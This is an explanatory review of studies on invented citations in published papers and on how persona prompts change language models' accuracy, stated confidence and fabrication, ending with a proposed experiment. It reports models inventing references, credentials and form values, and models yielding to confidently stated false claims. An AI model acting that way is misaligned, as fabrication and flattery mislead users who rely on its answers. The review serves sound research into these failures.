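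An ordinary web search is a poor way to check whether a reference is real, because web pages can repeat invented ones. *CiteAnchor* (2026) gives the example of a supposed survey on deploying language models. Several web pages cite it, but no bibliographic record exists, and the identifier attached to it belongs to a paper comparing search tools.

Software can do much of the searching, but it raises many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 were invented or had other serious problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 bad ones.

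False alarms matter more when invented references are rare. If 5 in every 1,000 references were invented and RefChecker performed as it did in this test, it would flag about 5 invented references and about 500 real ones, and a person would still have to check all the flagged references.

### Invented references in published papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 onwards. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which are archives of papers that may not have passed peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

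Their program searched two large indexes for each title and matched 95.1% of references. They used a language model to remove items that were not academic works and to correct badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A reference whose title can't be found may have been invented by a model, but it may also contain a typing error or belong to an obscure work. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase in unmatched references. If, hypothetically, 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would attribute 0.4% of the 2025 references to hallucination. This method cannot identify which references were invented, and it assumes that ordinary errors stayed about as common as before.

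The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the estimated excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 1.91% in SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few hallucinated references.

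They consider this estimate conservative. Their test checks only titles, so it misses references that combine a real title with false authors. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so an invented reference would pass if enough authors had copied it.

An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found the same upward trend by checking references one at a time. The team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

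These counts are far lower than Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may well lack. They also estimated how many of their detections were correct but not how many invented references they missed, so their figures are better evidence of the trend than of the total.

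Expert review does not reliably remove invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 such references that the detection company GPTZero found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

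### What audits cannot show about personas

None of these audits shows whether an expert persona makes models invent references more often. Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher in every prompt, Linardon and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o, and Niimi addressed GPT-4.1 as "an academic assistant". None of them repeated the questions with a neutral prompt for comparison.

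Naser used two roles but changed the task at the same time. The prompts that asked for references began "You are a research assistant", while the control prompts began "You are a knowledgeable research expert" and told the models not to cite any papers. None of the 3,030 control responses contained a formal reference. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause models to hallucinate them, and that models do not do so spontaneously. But the models may have just followed the instruction, so the result does not show how often a model with an expert persona cites papers when the prompt allows it.

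Published papers contain even less information about the cause. They rarely include the prompt, and the author may have used several models or none. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references (correlation of 0.44), which supports a link with language models in general. The *Lancet* team could not rule out deliberate fraud or paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts.

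Audits of published papers also count only the invented references that nobody removed. If an author checks ten references suggested by a model and deletes three invented ones, the audit misses those three. Later checks remove some more, though Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also compared bioRxiv preprints with their journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

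The number of invented references in published papers depends on how often models invent them and how often people notice. An expert persona could raise that number by making models invent more references or, even if they invented no more than with a neutral prompt, by making authors less likely to check.

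## Persona experiments with multiple-choice questions

Unlike the audits, controlled experiments compare persona prompts with a neutral prompt. Most use multiple-choice exams because a program can mark the answers. Results have ranged from modest gains to a loss of more than 20 percentage points, depending on the model, the exam and the wording of the persona.

### World-class experts and toddlers

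In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Google on two exams. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%. The second was a set of 300 MMLU-Pro questions in engineering, law and chemistry, each with ten answer options. The researchers asked every question 25 times with each prompt, at a temperature of 1.0.

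The baseline prompt had no persona. Eight other prompts described "a world-class expert" in a field such as physics, law or history. The remaining three described people who know little: a layperson, a young child and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

On GPQA, no expert persona reliably beat the baseline on any model. The only significant gain, of 9.8 percentage points, came from the young child persona on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With dozens of comparisons, an occasional gain like this can arise by chance. All three low-knowledge personas lowered the accuracy of o4-mini, and the toddler persona also lowered that of GPT-4o.

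Expert personas also produced no significant gain on MMLU-Pro for five of the six models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception and did better with five expert personas. The engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 14.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain, so Basil and colleagues suspect the gains are a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

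Matching the expert to the question did not help either. On GPQA, a physics expert persona did not significantly beat the baseline on physics questions, and neither did an expert in a neighbouring or unrelated field. This counts against the idea that the word "expert" makes a model imitate more reliable writers from its training text. However, the baseline's system prompt already described "a very intelligent assistant", which may have had some of the same effect.

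An expert persona from the wrong field had a stronger effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given an economist persona and a physics question, for example, the model often declined to answer, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. It declined in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, or 42%. This caution outside the stated field is consistent with the role-play account.

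### Longer personas, lower scores

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert personas made models less accurate on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They wrote each persona in three lengths. The shortest mathematician persona was "You are a mathematician", while the longest ran to about 150 tokens and described someone who double-checks every operation.

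Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. Judging by the baseline, these figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. In a second comparison, Hu and colleagues tested five small models with four kinds of system prompt. Two of the models, marked R1, were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

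| Model | Default prompt | Empty prompt | Matched expert | Average of 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | no default to remove | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matched expert persona lowered accuracy in all five models, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. It did about as badly as the average of all twelve personas, which included a storyteller and a safety monitor. The drop therefore seems to come from adding any persona and to have little to do with expertise.

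Hu and colleagues conjecture that a persona puts the network into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts learned in pretraining. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Longer personas hurt performance more, and the loss was generally larger in models whose post-training had emphasized following system prompts more.

They did not test the conjecture directly. A direct test might compare a persona with an equally long text that contains no instructions, or measure inside the network whether the persona weakens the stored fact. One of their results also does not fit easily with a simple version of the idea. If instructions interfered with recall, removing the default system prompt should have raised accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in all four models that had one. Perhaps a network is most accurate with the prompt it saw most often in training.

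Some of the drop in accuracy may not come from weaker factual recall. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social sciences, below the 25% expected from guessing. Hu and colleagues had no social scientist persona, so they used a helpful assistant persona for these questions. The same persona scored 68.0% on the exam's miscellaneous subjects, down from 74.2%. Weaker recall alone should not push accuracy below chance. Hu and colleagues scored each question by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and the persona may have changed those probabilities without affecting the model's knowledge of the facts.

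### Irrelevant details

Details in a persona that have nothing to do with the question can also change a score. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of different sizes on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in total. Nineteen tasks were multiple choice, and in the other eight the model worked out the answers to maths problems. They gave the models expert personas and personas with only a name ("Your name is Gustavo") or a favourite colour.

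They measured the effect of the irrelevant details by the worst case:

robustness = lowest value of (accuracy with the irrelevant persona − accuracy without a persona)

Suppose a model scores 70% without a persona and 71%, 70%, 69% and 64% with four different names. Its robustness is −6 points, because its lowest score with a name is 6 points below its score without a persona. A model unaffected by the names would have a robustness of zero.

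Names or colours had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. The measure takes the worst of twelve names or six colours, so chance alone will usually make it slightly negative but is unlikely to produce a drop of almost 30 points. Larger models were not significantly more robust. Telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers helped only those with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

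These results make small persona effects hard to interpret. If accuracy rises by two points when the prompt describes a physicist, a researcher needs to know how much it would have changed with a prompt about the colour green. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) had used a similar control, comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" on seven models. Scores varied much more across the personas than across the paraphrases, which mostly scored close to the baseline. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 points higher with the best persona than with the worst.

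Some differences between personas were consistent. The persona "person of atheism belief" was among the top ten on TruthfulQA for all seven models. On MMLU, personas with more education scored higher on average. Both findings fit the truthful-author account, in which a persona evokes a group of writers, and some groups are more reliable than others.

Job titles helped less. On law questions, the best legal persona ranked first and the baseline second, but the average legal persona ranked fourth. A lawyer persona might therefore help slightly with law, but the baseline beat every persona on MMLU as a whole.

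### Why the studies disagree

In the newer study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert personas did no significant harm on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models, never did significantly worse with personas written for the individual question, and it did significantly better on 37% of tasks when the persona named a specialised field. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found losses in every model.

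Model size explains part of the difference. Hu and colleagues took their MMLU figures from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that question-specific personas worked better in larger models. But size cannot explain all of it, because both studies included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The personas also differed. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used single phrases, close to the shortest version used by Hu and colleagues, which did the least damage. For the question-specific personas, another model read each question and its options and named the expertise required, so a question about waking a sleepwalker might get "an expert in somnambulism". Such a persona hints at the topic as well as assigning a role. In a task that tells models to rely on a passage over their own knowledge, one of the sample personas repeated that instruction. Gains from these personas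 may therefore come from the extra information rather than the claim of expertise.

The effect of expert personas also varied by subject. Across all nine models, they helped or made no difference on history questions, but hurt or made no difference on physics and engineering questions. The average effect over many subjects therefore depends on the exam's mix of subjects.

Finally, the studies differ in how small an effect they could detect. Luz de Araujo and colleagues, who counted non-significant changes as successes, used tasks that average about 800 questions. On such a task, the 3.6-point loss that Hu and colleagues found with their shortest personas would amount to 29 questions and could easily fail a significance test. Basil and colleagues report a confidence interval 11.5 points wide for the engineering expert, so they could also miss a 3.6-point loss. A finding of "no significant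 effect" in these studies is compatible with a modest loss or gain.

The models in these accuracy tests are also old, with the newest dating from 2025 and many from 2024 or earlier. Persona effects may have shrunk since then. Averaged over three exams, the gap between the best and worst personas was 20.77 points for GPT-3.5 but only 4.58 for GPT-4. However, larger models were no less sensitive to names and colours, so better models may not solve the problem. More recent comparisons, such as *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), use free answers instead.

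### Stated confidence

Even if a persona doesn't change a model's accuracy, it might change the confidence the model reports. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They gave each model ten questions at a time from MMLU and GPQA. The model answered the questions in one conversation and only estimated how many it would get right in another.

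They then repeated the test with an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. To compare these with the model's estimate of its own performance, they calculated an overplacement score:

overplacement = (confidence in the other person − accuracy in that role) − (confidence in itself − its own accuracy)

On the GPQA physics questions, for example, GPT-4o estimated that it would get 57.8% right but scored 41.1%, so it was overconfident by 16.7 points. If it had estimated that the expert would get 90% right and still scored 41.1% in the expert role, it would have been overconfident by 48.9 points in that role, and the overplacement score would have been about 32.

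All three models overplaced the expert and underplaced the layperson, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas inflate confidence, but their prompts don't quite support this. For the accuracy test, the prompt said "You are a" followed by the role. For the confidence test, it described someone called A, an expert or a layperson in the subject, and asked how many questions A would get right. Experts can reasonably be expected to do better than laypeople, so the result shows that the models have sensible beliefs about experts, not that an expert character overstates its own chances.

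Their experiment with demographic personas is a cleaner test, because both prompts addressed the model as the person. Here too, confidence changed while accuracy barely did. Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were underconfident with every persona, by amounts that varied with gender, race and age. GPT-4o varied much less. So a persona can change stated confidence on its own, at least in some models, though this experiment did not include expert personas.

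An earlier study found almost no effect. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, began the prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" and asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT for an answer and a confidence level. They compared the results by expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model gets 35 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 30 of 50 right at 60%, the gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 0.10.

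The error was 0.274 for the confident persona and 0.281 for the cautious one. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.568 and 0.595 respectively, neither much better than chance. The two personas' confidence distributions also looked nearly the same.

Several differences could explain the conflict with Xu and colleagues. "Confident" and "cautious" describe a manner, while "expert" and "layman" imply how much someone knows. Xiong and colleagues also asked for the answer and the confidence together, and models asked this way mostly report 80% to 100% confidence, whatever the question. That leaves a confident persona little room to raise the number, although a cautious one could still have lowered it.

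A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how it is asked. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a persona on 100 SimpleQA questions, its average confidence was 87% when it gave the answer and the confidence together, and 25% when it estimated its score separately. Its accuracy was 31% and 36%, respectively. A persona effect found with one method may well disappear with the other, and neither study tested its personas with both.

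### What the answer options hide

A multiple-choice exam cannot show whether an expert persona makes a model invent details, because the examiner supplies the possible answers. Suppose an exam asks how much a daily walk lowers blood pressure in people over seventy and offers 3%, 5%, 8% and 11%. A model told to act as a professor of cardiology can choose the wrong figure, but it has no opportunity to cite an invented study.

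The format also hides changes in willingness to guess. If a network encodes 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40 from four options, it scores about 70%. Outside the exam, it might answer "I don't know" to most of those 40 questions under a neutral prompt but answer them all under an expert persona. Its exam score would be the same either way, because the exam requires an answer to every question. The role-play account predicts that the persona reduces such abstentions, so an unchanged score is no evidence against it.

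In the MMLU test by Hu and colleagues, the models could not abstain because the score depended only on the probabilities of the four answer letters. Basil and colleagues could see refusals because their models wrote out a reply, but their exams had no "I don't know" option.

Luz de Araujo and Roth included one exam, BBQ, that lets the model answer "unknown". BBQ tests social bias by giving a short passage about two people and asking a question about them. In half of the cases the passage does not contain the answer, and "unknown" is correct. The share of "unknown" answers differed between the most and least cautious personas by 9 percentage points for GPT-4 and 46 for GPT-3.5, so personas can change how often a model commits to an answer. But BBQ only requires the model to notice that a passage lacks the answer, which is easier than noticing that its memory contains no suitable study.

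## Persona experiments with free answers

When answers are free-form, a persona can change how many questions a model attempts as well as how many it gets right. Suppose a cautious persona attempts 60 of 100 questions, gets 48 right and invents answers to the other 12. An expert persona attempts 95, gets 52 right and invents answers to the other 43. As shares of all questions asked, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points and fabrication by 31.

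If every reply is either right, invented or an abstention, then

change in fabrication rate = change in attempt rate − change in accuracy

The expert here attempted 35 more questions and got 4 more right, so it invented 35 − 4 = 31 more answers. Readers can't work out the fabrication rate from a study that reports only accuracy, because an expert that attempted 64 questions and got the same 52 right would show the same 4-point gain with no extra inventions.

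Totals can also hide changes in the answers to individual questions. The expert's 52 right answers may include all 48 that the cautious character got right, plus 4 lucky guesses. They may instead include only 43 of those 48, plus 9 new ones, in which case the expert persona has made the network miss five questions it could answer. To find such cases, researchers first have to establish which questions the network can answer under a plain prompt.

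### Errors on facts the network has stored

Simhi and colleagues did this for three small networks, using about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Their test required six right answers in six attempts. Natural Questions was much harder. Llama-3.1-8B passed the test on 30.8% of those questions, less than half its rate on TriviaQA.

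They also checked how much the result depends on the details of the test. For 1,000 TriviaQA questions, they varied the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the worked examples in the prompt. On average, two versions of the test put 92% to 94% of the questions in the same category. Agreement fell to about 80% when they removed the worked examples, so which facts count as known for a network depends partly on how the prompt demonstrates the task.

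Simhi and colleagues then repeated the known questions with four kinds of text in front of them:

- *Truthful* prompts ask for accurate, fact-based answers.
- *Persona* prompts are requests for help in ten different voices.
- The *Alice and Bob* prompt describes two students taking a hard test on which a guess is better than no answer, and contains deliberate typing errors.
- *Realistic* prompts imitate ordinary requests to a chatbot, along with instructions that begin "You are a knowledgeable assistant".

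The table gives the share of known facts that each network then got wrong.

| Network and question set | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 3.73% | 3.97% | 4.05% | 4.22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 5.21% | 5.32% | 4.85% | 6.18% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 4.94% | 4.94% | 5.93% | 6.38% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Natural Questions | 7.07% | 8.24% | 8.97% | 8.98% |
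| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 10.59% | 11.86% | 12.57% | 13.91% |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 9.16% | 9.67% | 12.52% | 12.32% |

Persona prompts caused more errors than truthful prompts in five of the six rows, but the difference exceeded one percentage point only for Mistral on Natural Questions. For Llama on TriviaQA, persona prompts caused the fewest errors of the four kinds of prompt.

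The ten persona prompts are written in the voices of different users, including a nervous speaker who keeps saying "um", an Australian, a bartender and an elderly grandmother. None makes the model an expert. The closest thing to an expert persona is the "knowledgeable assistant" in the realistic setting, and that setting had the lowest or joint lowest error rate in five rows of the table. But the instruction also tells the model not to speculate, and the setting mixes it with ordinary requests for help, so the table does not isolate the effect of the word "knowledgeable".

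The error rates, from about 4% to 14%, probably overstate how many errors the added text caused. Every known fact had passed six attempts, so the error rate before the change was zero by construction. A network that gets a certain question right 95% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all six attempts (0.95⁶), but will still fail one time in twenty afterwards, even without the added text. The new prompts also had only one worked example, while the knowledge test had three. None of the four settings used a prompt with one example and no added text, which would have shown how many errors came from these two causes.

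Simhi and colleagues counted any reply other than the reference answer as a hallucination. In a hand check of 40 such replies, only one was essentially correct. But the rule also counts abstentions as errors, so the experiment cannot show whether a persona makes a model more willing to guess. It measures misstatements of stored facts, not invented details.

Different prompts also caused errors on different facts. To compare two kinds of prompt, Simhi and colleagues divided the number of errors that both caused by the number that at least one caused. If two prompts each cause 100 errors and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. Within the same network, the overlaps ranged from 0.29 to 0.47. A professor persona that makes a network misdate a famous study may therefore not cause that error when the persona is worded slightly differently. Researchers who test only one wording of a persona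 can easily mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the role.

### Repairing the errors by steering

The six-answer test could be wrong about what a network has stored, so Simhi and colleagues checked it by steering. They recorded the network's activations at the last token of right answers and of wrong ones, averaged each group, and added the difference while the network answered new questions:

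new activation = old activation + 5 × (average for right answers − average for wrong answers)

They added the vector in 48 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the national animal of Greenland. If adding it changes the answer from "Arctic fox" to "polar bear", the network must already have had some basis for the right answer.

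On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts, depending on the model and the setting, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown facts, which the model had got wrong in all six attempts. The ranges on Natural Questions were wider, at 7% to 23% for known facts and 2% to 7% for unknown facts. In the least favourable comparison, Gemma with the Alice and Bob prompt, steering corrected 7.3% of errors on known facts and 4.9% on unknown facts. Steering also made up to 7% of the correct answers wrong.

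The consistent gap is good evidence that the two groups of errors differ on average, but much weaker evidence about any particular error, because steering left roughly four in five errors on known facts uncorrected. The few successes on supposedly unknown facts may be lucky guesses, or the network may have stored those facts but not produced them in six attempts. Gekhman and colleagues found stored facts that a model did not produce even in 1,000 attempts.

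### Errors the network is sure of

Simhi and colleagues tested whether a network is uncertain when it misstates a fact it has stored. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold between certain and uncertain at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They used 56 realistic prompts and also tested instruction-tuned versions of the three networks.

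Simhi and colleagues first removed any reply that might be a correct answer worded differently, which eliminated 10% to 45% of the apparent errors. Between 9% and 43% of the remaining errors on known facts were above the threshold, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

Instruction training seemed to make the errors more certain. In the original Mistral network, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. (These are internal probabilities, and a model's wording can sound more or less confident than its probabilities suggest.)

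Errors made with high certainty also recurred more often than other errors when the prompt changed. For Llama on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, they overlapped by 26% between prompts, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. They therefore seem less dependent on wording than most errors, and harder to remove. Prompts asking the model to reflect on its answer were worst at catching them, methods that abstain when the model is uncertain were somewhat better, and classifiers trained on the model's activations were best.

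### Answers that look more expert

Unlike the persona prompts in the last experiment, those in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* give the model an expert role. The researchers wrote 1,140 open-ended questions for 38 roles, including a cardiologist, an economist and a software architect. GPT-4o mini answered each question with a neutral prompt, a plain label such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and two prompts that used a longer role description from a prepared collection. A text-similarity search matched the description to the question for one of these two prompts, and a second model did so for the other.

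Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from one to five on six qualities without being told which prompt produced each one. The table gives the averages for four of the six.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.693 |
| Plain expert label | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.626 |
| Role matched by similarity | 3.986 | 3.896 | 4.514 | 4.780 |
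| Role matched by a model | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.809 |

All three expert prompts made the answers seem deeper but less clear, and accuracy hardly changed. The average score over all six qualities was almost the same with a neutral prompt (4.390) as with the best-matched role (4.382), because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity partly cancelled out.

The accuracy score is only the impression of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, because nobody checked the answers against sources. A made-up trial with a plausible name would lower the score only if the judge detected it, and the judge may have as much difficulty telling whether a cardiology reference is real as the model that wrote it. The researchers also acknowledge that a judge may favour long or technical answers.

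The answers written in the matched roles were substantially longer than the neutral ones, which could also increase the number of false details. If 90% of the checkable claims in each answer are true, a neutral answer with 10 claims contains one false claim and an expert answer with 20 contains two, though both might reasonably get the same mark for accuracy. The study did not count claims, so it cannot show whether this happened.

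The expert roles did best on questions that asked for advice. On 850 of these, such as whether to worry about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, the best-matched role averaged 4.403 and the neutral prompt 4.376. On 284 questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, the neutral prompt scored higher, 4.435 to 4.319. The researchers read some of the answers and found that those given in expert roles often added caveats and structured recommendations.

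Those caveats don't fit well with the simple role-play account, under which an expert persona should sound more confident. But doctors do hedge when asked about chest pain, so a more careful description of the character could make the account fit the result. The plain expert label scored slightly lower on safety than the neutral prompt, while the longer descriptions scored higher, so the extra caution may come from the content of the descriptions rather than the claim of expertise.

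### Playing a character well

Role-playing benchmarks reward a model for staying in character, so they can show whether convincing performances come with more false statements. In *FURINA*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 20 characters, half in English and half in Chinese. Ten were established characters that the models could know from training, and the other ten were new, so a model could learn about them only from the prompt.

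The benchmark stops a group conversation at 7,181 points and has the model write the character's next line. GPT-4.1 then compares this line with its own. A line that it judges much better earns 3 points, a slightly better one 1, a tie 0.5 and a worse one 0. The final score is a percentage of the maximum, so a model that ties every time scores about 17%.

To measure hallucination, Wu and colleagues had another model search GPT-4.1's written explanations for remarks that a line contained a hallucination. GPT-4.1 made each comparison twice, with the order of the lines reversed, and a line counted as hallucinated only if both explanations mentioned the problem. For established characters, they used only lines that depended on general knowledge, such as which school house a character in a novel belongs to. The table gives some results for these characters.

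| Model | English score | English hallucination rate | Chinese score | Chinese hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 2.0% | 26.6 | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 4.5% | 43.9 | 8.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, reasoning | 42.0 | 3.9% | 50.7 | 2.4% |
| o3 | 49.9 | 1.9% | 55.7 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5 | 8.0% | 77.2 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 37.6 | 13.2% | 76.4 | 6.2% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between role-playing quality and reliability. The Chinese results partly support this. GPT-4o rarely hallucinated but played its characters least convincingly, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest role-playing score in the table but hallucinated about three times as often as GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-V3 did badly on both measures, and in English o3 had both the highest score and the lowest hallucination rate, which Wu and colleagues note as an exception.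 Since o3 avoided the trade-off in English, it probably results from how developers have trained the other models.

Letting a model reason at length before it replies had mixed effects too. It raised Qwen3-32B's English hallucination rate from 6.7% to 13.7% for established characters, but lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's Chinese rate from 4.5% to 2.4%.

Part of the trade-off could also come from the scoring. A model whose lines are much better than GPT-4.1's a third of the time and worse the rest of the time scores 33%, twice as much as a model that always ties. The rule rewards bold lines and penalizes failures only lightly, as ordinary exams reward guessing.

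The study compares models that all play a character throughout, so it cannot show whether a given model would have made fewer errors without one. Its hallucination measure also depends on GPT-4.1 detecting contradictions, which leaves out the details that a character can add freely.

A model playing an expert may invent a qualification. The prompt "You are a professor of cardiology" does not specify where the professor trained, so if a patient asks, a good role-player names a medical school, just as the Claude model running a vending business invented a blazer and tie for itself. Nothing in the character's profile contradicts the answer, and in a game it is part of the performance, but on a health website it is a false credential that may persuade the patient to trust the rest of the reply.

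Invented credentials are also unusually easy to identify. A language model has no medical degree, so if it names a university that the prompt did not supply, the answer is made up. Checking a reference may take a long search, and the reference may turn out to be real. The share of conversations in which a model claims a degree would measure how consistently it stays in character, but would not by itself show how often it invents studies. A model could say it is an AI and still cite a paper that does not exist.

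### Confident users and short answers

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at the company Giskard AI studied two parts of a prompt other than the persona. In *Phare* (2025), they tested how the user's tone and instructions about length affect false answers from 17 models in English, French and Spanish.

In one test, each model received 580 false or controversial claims about subjects such as alternative medicine, conspiracy theories and fictional diseases. The user sounded unsure in some messages ("Could it be true that...") and confident in others ("I firmly believe that..."). Three other models judged each reply by majority vote, and a reply passed if it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty. Ten of the 17 models did significantly worse with confident users, by up to 15%.

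The seven models without a significant effect were the three Claude models, the three Llama models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The ten affected models included both of OpenAI's, both of Mistral's and both of DeepSeek's. These differences between developers suggest that post-training has a lot to do with how easily a user can lead a model into agreement, although the developers' training texts also differ.

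The other test used questions based on satirical articles and misleading forum posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A reply named Italy, described a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders and credited the story to *Le Monde*. Le Jeune and colleagues used either a neutral system prompt or one that asked for a brief answer. The request for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%.

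They suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain what is wrong with the question. An instruction to answer "in a few words" suits "Italy" much better than an explanation of why the story is satire. If that is right, an expert persona that lengthens answers could help a model reject a false premise but also give it more room to invent details. A persona study that does not record answer length may attribute an effect of length to expertise.

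Neither test varied the model's own persona, so we can only guess how a confident user would affect a professor character. A user who writes "I'm sure there is a study showing a fall of 11%" gives the professor a conclusion, a number and a reason to agree. A firm professor might correct the user, but one who wants to be helpful might cite Harlan and Voss.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested models that fill in forms for other software. One request was for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the software needed the location as coordinates. The sample reply gave precise coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town. When a request left out required information, models tended to make it up instead of withholding the form. These errors don't depend on a persona or a confident tone. An empty field that requires a precise value seems to be enough, and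 references are made up of such fields.

The models in these tests did not reason at length before answering, and all date from 2025 or earlier. The contrast between o3 and Qwen3 in the role-playing results suggests that newer models may respond differently.

### Varying the persona and checking the references

None of these four studies gives a model an expert role and also checks its statements against outside sources. An experiment that does both would have to count invention, misstatement and abstention separately, and the choice of questions is the most important part of the design.

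Researchers could ask for one reference per question, with web search turned off. A third of the questions should concern well-known studies that the model has cited correctly several times under a neutral prompt. Errors on these would show that the persona impairs the model's recall of facts it has learned. Another third should concern obscure studies that the model has failed to cite. More attempts to answer these would show that the persona makes the model more willing to guess. The rest should be about studies of invented drugs, where the only right answer is to abstain.

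Researchers should also compare the prompt for a professor of cardiology with a neutral prompt of the same length, a prompt for a professor of another subject, and a prompt for a persona with no claim to expertise, such as a gardener. If the model invents as many references as a gardener as it does as a cardiologist, the cause is the role-playing and not the expertise. This is a serious possibility, because matched experts did about as badly as the average persona in the multiple-choice tests by Hu and colleagues. Researchers should test each prompt in several wordings, because different wordings cause errors on different facts. They should also test it with and without a sentence allowing the model to say that it does not know, since a persona may have no effect once the model has that permission.

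People who do not know which prompt produced each reference should then look up every one. They should record whether all its details match one real work, whether it gets some details of a real work wrong, or whether no such work exists. Researchers should report the fabrication rate both per question asked and per reference given, along with the abstention rate.

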